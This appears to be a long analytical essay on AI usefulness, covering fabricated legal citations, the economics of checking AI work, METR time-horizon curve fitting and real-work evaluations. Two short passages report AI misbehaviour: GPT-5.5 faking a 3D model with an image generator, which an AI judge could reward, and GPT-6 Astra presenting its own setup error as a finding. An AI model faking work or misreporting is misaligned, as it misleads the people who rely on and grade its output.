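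New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered". That is hard to judge without knowing how many filings written with AI were correct.

An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. A look-up takes moments and fines can run to thousands of dollars, so checking was worth the time. Most of those caught were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer, and without AI they might have had no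 help at all. That excuse doesn't apply to the licensed lawyers involved in more than 800 of the cases.

Other legal errors take much longer to find. Hicks notes that someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point it's cited for, and that only a lawyer who knows the client will spot a needless concession. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his brief contained made-up quotations from real cases. His correction only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed what the courts had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

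### Useful, but at whose expense?

Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, accepts most of the argument that imperfect output can be useful. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024), she described asking Claude to proofread a newsletter. Four of its eight suggestions identified mistakes to fix, and a fifth identified a real error inside a quotation. White found this "pretty decent", presumably because an author can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

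She objects that a user's calculation leaves out the harm to other people. She lists the electricity and water that models use, the badly paid workers who label data and sift through disturbing material, the writing that companies took without consent, lost jobs, and the junk text filling the web. She also doubts that some of the tasks need doing, since writing a report faster achieves nothing if nobody reads it. In the worked example, the 22 minutes saved benefit society only if they outweigh the harm to everyone else, which the user's calculation doesn't measure.

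Parts of White's case are out of date. She compared the tools to a sloppy intern and thought they could not produce novel ideas, a view that is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof. The benefits are now larger than those she weighed, although the industry also uses more electricity. Her complaints about labour and consent never depended on how well the models worked. Her argument that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a tool that is "kind of useful" is a claim about revenue and needs financial evidence.

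White's and Tay's views are compatible. Masley (2025), in *AI can be bad without being useless*, points out that a person can wish everyone would give up alcohol and still admit that it adds a lot to some people's lives. The usefulness argument is only about whether a tool helps its user, which is a separate question from whether the world is better off with it.

### Why people stop checking

White also thinks that people trust these tools too much and that warning labels don't stop them. This threatens the usefulness argument more directly, because the 38 minutes in the example depend on someone doing the check every time. Scientists skip even easy checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 citations from 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of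 them.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational worker, not just a careless one, may stop checking if mistakes harm the employer more than the worker. In the example, checking and redoing takes an average of 38 minutes, against 5 for using the draft unseen, and prevents 30 errors per hundred tasks. The extra 33 minutes are therefore worthwhile for the worker only if the worker would personally lose more than 33/0.3 = 110 minutes from each error. The employer loses 1,200. If the worker has less than 110 minutes at stake and skips the check, the employer's average loss per task, including the worker's time, rises from 62 minutes to 5 + 0.32 × 1,200 = 389.

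A better model can leave an employer worse off. Suppose only 8% of drafts are bad, and a check still catches fifteen out of sixteen of those. Checking now finds so few bad drafts that it is worthwhile only for a worker with more than 260 minutes at stake. Someone with 200 minutes at stake would have checked the old model's drafts but will not check the new one's, so the employer's average loss rises from 62 minutes to 101. If the worker had kept checking, it would have fallen to about 31. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where better AI makes some workers less valuable to their employers. Workers who are good at spotting errors tend to gain the most.

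*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of having an expert check it. Firms would then use the work without waiting for a person to review it. Employers can resist by making checks cheaper or by making the person who skips them pay more for the resulting errors, as courts do when they fine lawyers for invented citations. Those fines may have contributed to this year's fall in such citations, though better models would produce the same pattern.

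### Both useless and dangerous?

Defenders of AI sometimes accuse its critics of contradicting themselves. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon makes this charge against *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book says that AI "does not work" for an overwhelmingly large portion of the world's people, but it also documents translators, illustrators and editors who lost work to it. The essay argues that if the output were truly garbage, "literally nobody would want it".

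A critic can consistently say that AI works well enough to attract buyers but too badly for the people who depend on its output. A publisher may replace a translator with a bad machine translation because it is cheap. The publisher finds the tool useful, but the translator loses a job and readers get a worse book. The errors themselves can also do harm, as when judges have to search for court cases that an AI invented.

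The charge does succeed against a stronger claim. According to the essay, Bender told an audience in November 2024 that a language model's correct answers are correct by pure chance, so one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random replies. A random process would not match experts on 72% of seven-hour tasks, and people who regularly pick out the good answers and discard the rest get something the toy could not give them.

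### Useful now does not mean better later

None of this supports a forecast. The worked example uses only today's success rate and the effort of checking today's output. Google Scholar became standard even though one of its basic flaws remained, so a tool can be useful for decades without such a flaw being fixed.

Users can also fail to notice progress. If a model's success rate in the example tripled from 10% to 30%, the tool would still waste the worker's time, but a further rise to 40% would make it worth using. A small improvement might therefore bring a sudden rush of new users after a long period in which a larger improvement attracted none.

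## Can the data tell steady growth from levelling off?

A worker can judge an AI tool by its current success rate, but a forecaster also needs to know the shape of the curve behind it. Some people read METR's time horizon data as an exponential and others as the lower half of an S-curve, but the two curves would have looked almost the same for most of the period in dispute.

### How METR measures a time horizon

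METR records how long professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity take on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier, counting only successful attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of those times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2). The set introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to less than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of them have no valid human time, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

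Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task of length *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that near-copies don't dominate the result.

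Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

METR's results for GPT-5, for example, gave a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so solving 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/*β*) gives a *β* of about 0.8. The same curve puts the 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and the 99% horizon at about half a minute.

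The half-minute figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, says in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, that the present tests can't establish a 99% horizon. He estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend isn't built into its method.

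### Why the two curves look alike

The standard S-curve has the formula

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* now stands for the date, *C* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection point. Long before *t*₀ the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the S-curve is almost equal to *C*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). That is its matching exponential. Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives

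1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)).

With a doubling time of four months, the second term is 1 at the inflection point and halves with every four months before it.

| Date | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|
| 12 months before inflection | 1.125 |
| 8 months before | 1.25 |
| 4 months before | 1.5 |
| At inflection | 2 |
| 4 months after | 3 |
| 12 months after | 9 |

Kwa puts METR's error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. A 12.5% gap a year before inflection is therefore too small to detect in any single measurement, and even the twofold gap at inflection is no larger than a typical error bar.

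An analyst also doesn't know the matching exponential in advance, and usually fits one to the same data. If the data have begun to bend, the fitted exponential tilts to follow them, which narrows the gap further. On the other hand, all the models take the same tests, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. This makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the error bars suggest.

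Changes in the doubling time are a better clue than the height of the curve. An S-curve's percentage growth rate is *k* multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still to go, so a doubling time that starts at four months has stretched to eight by the inflection point. That rate can never rise on a single S-curve, but it did rise for METR's horizon. The horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025, and about every four in more recent data. One S-curve therefore can't fit the whole record, but two or three in succession could, and the last of them could be near its end.

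### The Wharton fit

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani said in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a bend had already happened. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Scott Alexander later used this fit as his top example of a bend called too early.

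The date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR works with logarithms, so that a twofold miss counts the same for every model. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds when the true figure is 2, the tenfold mistake amounts to only 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. Missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes by 10% is an error of 16 minutes, or about 260 when squared, which counts nearly 3,000 times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and over a year or so an exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve are hard to tell apart.

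Logarithms suit METR's data better than raw time because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Least squares on raw time assumes that METR measured a two-second horizon and a three-hour horizon to within the same number of minutes, which is false. Fitting raw time does give more weight to recent models, and there is a case for that, since a slowdown would appear there first.

Ge and colleagues also tested the curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. But an S-curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best S-curve can't do worse than the best exponential when both are fitted and compared using the same data and measure of error. METR's exponential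 was also at a disadvantage because it had been fitted to logarithms, while the comparison measured errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Their other model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's base ability and one for the boost from training it to reason. Base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps rising until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took over as base models slowed, and that growth will end unless another breakthrough of the same size arrives. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one will.

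The error scores don't help much in choosing between versions of this model. The version with two S-curves scored 204, and the version with two exponentials scored 2,875. But the second version includes METR's plain exponential, which scored 340, as the special case where the reasoning boost is zero. This more flexible formula did eight times worse only because it was fitted to individual passes and fails but scored on horizons.

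They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The algebra supports their claim that these forecasts are fragile. But they also said in their paper's abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and 15 points fitted in this way can't establish that.

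### What later models did

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the Wharton curve implies a ceiling of twice the horizon on 6 June, its inflection date. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 45 minutes for 6 June, which puts the ceiling near three and a half hours.

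METR had already measured one model above that level when the paper came out. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the true figure could still have been below the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of it above the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change would have to account for more than a threefold difference for the curve to be right.

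The model with two S-curves took longer to test, because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattened. By November, public models had reached 27 hours. That is above even the old exponential, which Cotra calculated in March would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks, so the size of the miss is uncertain, but both the plateau and the exponential that Ge and colleagues criticised now look too low.

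The failure of their curves doesn't rule out S-curves in general. Anyone could fit a new one with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point to November's data, and it would match the past just as well.

### Four shapes and one set of data

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tested the shapes more evenly. Moss treated METR's tasks like exam questions, where the chance of a pass depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty depends on the task's length plus a random part. Moss then let ability follow one of four paths over time. A straight line gives exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic gives growth that keeps accelerating, a power law can give either of these or growth that slows, and an S-curve levels off.

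All four fitted about equally well, even when Moss tested them on results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different.

| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

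These are average dates, and the ranges around them are wide. For the straight line, the 95% range for one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029. The ranges should be wider still, because Moss treated the human times as exact. On choosing between the shapes, Moss advised "Your priors rule here", meaning that a forecaster's existing beliefs will determine the answer.

A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the newer data, and that the other curves would probably fit poorly over the whole period since 2019. Moss refitted the curves to all the available data and found much the same result. Including the older AI models added a visible kink at about the time growth sped up, which no single smooth curve fits well, but Moss doubted that such old models should influence a forecast.

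They disagreed more sharply about the 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success" could refer to a task of average difficulty or to one picked at random. The random task gives a shorter horizon, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Moss claimed that METR had reported the version for average tasks, overstating practical ability about tenfold. METR's side answered that its curve already passes through the results of every task at each length. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong but still doubted that the method accounts properly for the spread in difficulty. For one recent model, Moss's versions gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

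A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The difference probably comes from the estimated task lengths. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and if an estimate is badly off, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length. Moss's model counts that as real variation in difficulty. An 80% horizon is therefore much less trustworthy than the trend. In Moss's figures, switching between the two definitions moves the one-month date by one to two years, which is less than the effect of whether progress levels off.

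### How far off could a horizon be?

Kwa says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also warns that a horizon measures the amount of human work the AI replaces, not how long the AI can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Some of the imprecision comes from conventions for measuring human time. Replacing the geometric mean of human times with the ordinary average would increase task lengths by about 25%, and timing the best engineers instead of merely skilled ones would reduce them.

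Other errors come from the fitting. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR, Alexander Barry describes a mistake, corrected that March, that had raised some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. He also found that when he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The standard curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted slope gentler, which moves the point where the curve crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

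Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of formula. The longest tasks also probably take less time than METR estimates, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

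Most of these errors don't change the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the line on the logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows with task length. Suppose METR's tasks are recorded as taking from 1 to 1,000 minutes, but the longest really takes 500. If the error builds up smoothly, each true length is the recorded length raised to the power 0.9 (because 1,000^0.9 is about 500). Growth on the logarithmic scale is then 0.9 times as fast, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.

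An outside check, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and so change the slope. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 if its guesses about long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

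Kwa still stands by the long-run slope because the data range from seconds to hours, so errors of a factor of two matter little. That argument holds for the average pace since 2019, but it is much weaker for the last year or two, when any levelling off would have to appear and for which METR has the fewest tasks with measured times.

### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis raises a more basic objection, that capability has no scale with equal units. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, but if nobody can say how much better, refining the statistics cannot settle whether AI is improving exponentially.

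Nguyen and Fithian's findings partly support him. They re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. If difficulty flattens or steepens again for tasks longer than a day, the horizon could rise sharply or stall even if the underlying pace of progress stays the same.

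They also partly answer Lewis. In their statistical model, adding a fixed amount to an AI model's ability multiplies its odds of success on every task by the same factor, so a unit of ability means the same thing throughout the scale, at least for these tasks. Ability measured this way tracks the logarithm of METR's horizon almost perfectly, so exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours, is roughly linear growth in ability. Both descriptions fit the same AI models on the same tests, so it makes little sense to argue over which is the real shape of progress.

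The Wharton inflection point also depends on the scale. An S-curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis, because it bends downwards from the start. The claims that AI passed its inflection point in June 2025 and that its growth is exponential are both about progress measured in hours.

Some questions have the same answer whichever scale is used. If models stopped improving, their scores would level off on every scale. A flat score on one test doesn't prove that they have stopped, though, because scores also level off when a test runs out of hard questions. A forecast that AI will complete half of all year-long programming tasks by a certain date needs a clear set of tasks and a pass mark, but not a unit of intelligence. Lewis's objection is therefore strongest against claims about how fast AI is improving, and weaker against claims that it will reach a stated level.

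### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6's horizon was already longer than that. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, but METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

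METR had replaced tasks before. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported that the January set gave the same long-run doubling time as the old one, 196 days. This was only a partial test, because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and were also improving at work that is harder to score.

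The update's doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence that the curve has not already bent. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and had reached its inflection point, the doubling time should now be close to eight months. Errors in the human times could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

The figure is much weaker evidence against growth levelling off soon. Moss's range for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, means the growth rate is uncertain by about 16%. If METR's new figure is about as uncertain, a 16% slowdown could go unnoticed. The growth rate of an S-curve has fallen by 16% when the curve reaches 16% of its ceiling, so with the present figure at 27 hours, the ceiling could be about 170 hours, roughly one working month. In that case, AI would never manage the year-long tasks that simple extrapolation predicts for autumn 2028.

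Such a curve would reach its inflection point around August 2027, at about 85 hours. An exponential projected from today's 27 hours would then be at about 140 hours, and the gap between them would still be within METR's usual error bars. By August 2028, the levelling curve would be at about 155 hours and the exponential at about 1,400, so they would be easy to tell apart if METR had tasks long enough to show the difference.

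Building those tasks will be slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would use 10,000 hours of skilled work, or five working years, and some of those people would fail to finish. Estimating the times would take less work, but estimates are the weakest part of the present data. Scoring also gets harder, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a month of research was worth doing. In January Kwa argued that most projects lasting months involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. METR had no task that could show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who reports to a manager throughout, or only one who works alone from a written brief.

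## Do gains on tests carry over to ordinary work?

Before a firm benefits from a better AI model, somebody has to build a product around it, staff have to learn to use the product, and the firm must need the extra output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades even if METR's curve keeps rising.

### Inventing, building and adopting

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, such as a better way of training models, from building products that use it and from adopting those products. For adoption, people have to learn what a product is good for, and organisations and laws may then have to change before it can be fully used.

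The essay's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

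They give two more examples in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Nearly a year after the first reasoning models came out, hardly anyone was using them, and use rose dramatically only when GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Because a single product update ended the first delay and the second has lasted decades, slow adoption in one field is weak evidence of how long it will take in another.

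The obvious objection is that a good enough AI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the work needed to adopt it. It could learn a firm's procedures from its files, rewrite the old software it has to connect to, and train the staff. AI developers also face few of the usual barriers to adoption, so AI could speed up research on better AI long before hospitals or courts had adapted to it. In his reply to the essay, Scott Alexander stressed self-improvement and disputed the claim that AI is spreading slowly.

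Narayanan and Kapoor said his reply "mostly talks past us". They argue that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design, and in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that recursively improves itself. Their argument is convincing for air traffic control, where many institutions have to agree before anything changes, but less so for AI research, since METR has now estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

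They also call their thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. It is hard to deny that AI affects society only when people use it, but adoption needn't take decades, because each step could be quick. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. If so, test scores can't settle the matter, and the useful evidence is about how AI performs at work and what people produce with it.

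### Reliability and accuracy

A capable model can make a poor product if nobody can tell when it will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the predictability of failures separately from accuracy, testing 15 models on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. In the other, an agent deals with airline customers. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

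Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and asked each model how confident it was in its work.

To measure consistency, they took the share of attempts that succeeded on each task, *p*, and averaged this score over all the tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task, or fails in all five, scores 1 for consistency. Four successes score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the others, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task in three of five attempts, so its consistency is 0.04. A manager could safely give the first agent its 60 tasks, but would have to check everything the second one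 did.

Across models released in the 24 months to mid-2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Recent models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke the airline's rules much less often. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the instructions were just reworded. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

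An earlier version of the study covered 14 models over 18 months and contained a mistake in the consistency calculation. Correcting the mistake and adding newer models did not change the conclusion. It is still based on only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the best models of late 2026 came out too late to be included.

The gap in consistency also has to close if accuracy gets high enough. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts can't score below (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96, on consistency, however its failures are spread across tasks. But models may take a long time to get that accurate on hard tasks. Until they do, their usefulness depends largely on whether a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread despite their unreliability because programmers check the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one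 task in ten may be a useful assistant, but a company could not let it issue refunds unsupervised.

### Work that needs judgement

According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November 2026 update failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. The ratings suggest that the gap is closing, but two verbal ratings a year apart can't show how fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

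*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results against a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

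A model can score 65% on a test and still rarely produce acceptable work. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, a model meets each one independently with the same probability, and the work is acceptable only if it meets all ten. If that probability is 65%, only 1.3% of the work is acceptable (0.65¹⁰). The acceptable share rises to 14% if the probability is 82%, and to 82% if it is 98%. A model could therefore improve steadily for a long time while remaining almost useless on its own, and then become able to do the task fairly suddenly.

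Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from its test. This was reasonable, but if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, its average score will understate progress.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index therefore misses something that matters at work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and prefer their own output to better work by people.

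Epoch's tasks aren't typical of the economy. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range, with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

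This rise is only partly due to better models. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional programs to work with, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. Employers can provide all of these too, so the rise still reflects what they could now get from AI.

The Center also tried using an AI as the judge. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D model. Such mistakes matter for future progress as well as for grading, because a developer who trained an AI on this judge's verdicts would sometimes reward it for faking.

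The models' success rates were about the same or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer. Models could write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, so its curve can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

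### Inside OpenAI

If slow adoption were the main obstacle, AI developers should have the least trouble. Their staff understand the models and can use them freely. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI also estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

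| Time a person would need | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula turns these percentages into rough time horizons. With the geometric midpoint of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as input, it gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for the March figures and about 2.2 hours for the October figures. At that pace the horizon doubles every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The October horizon was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reported for public models in November.

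The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. That calculation is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At 80% success, he puts the horizons implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If these estimates are roughly right, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which resembles what Rabanser and colleagues found.

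One explanation is that many failures at work have little to do with a task's length. A vague request or a missing password can stop an agent in the first five minutes. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as models improve, in which case OpenAI's figures would understate the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to write those tasks more clearly than a busy colleague would.

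Success also varied by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A monitoring agent can use a steady stream of numbers to tell whether something has gone wrong. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast enough under heavy use, which probably makes mistakes more likely and slower to discover.

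Fortune (2026) also reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours. People still decided which results to pursue. But researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, so agents can evidently speed up work that they can't finish alone.

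### Changes in what programmers produce

Sceptics still often cite a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial remains good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to be careful with the polls of Anthropic's staff. But it is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

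METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had also been in the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newcomers took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the results understated the benefit. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that it needed another way to measure the speedup.

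Studies of whole firms and markets avoid that problem, but they have others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

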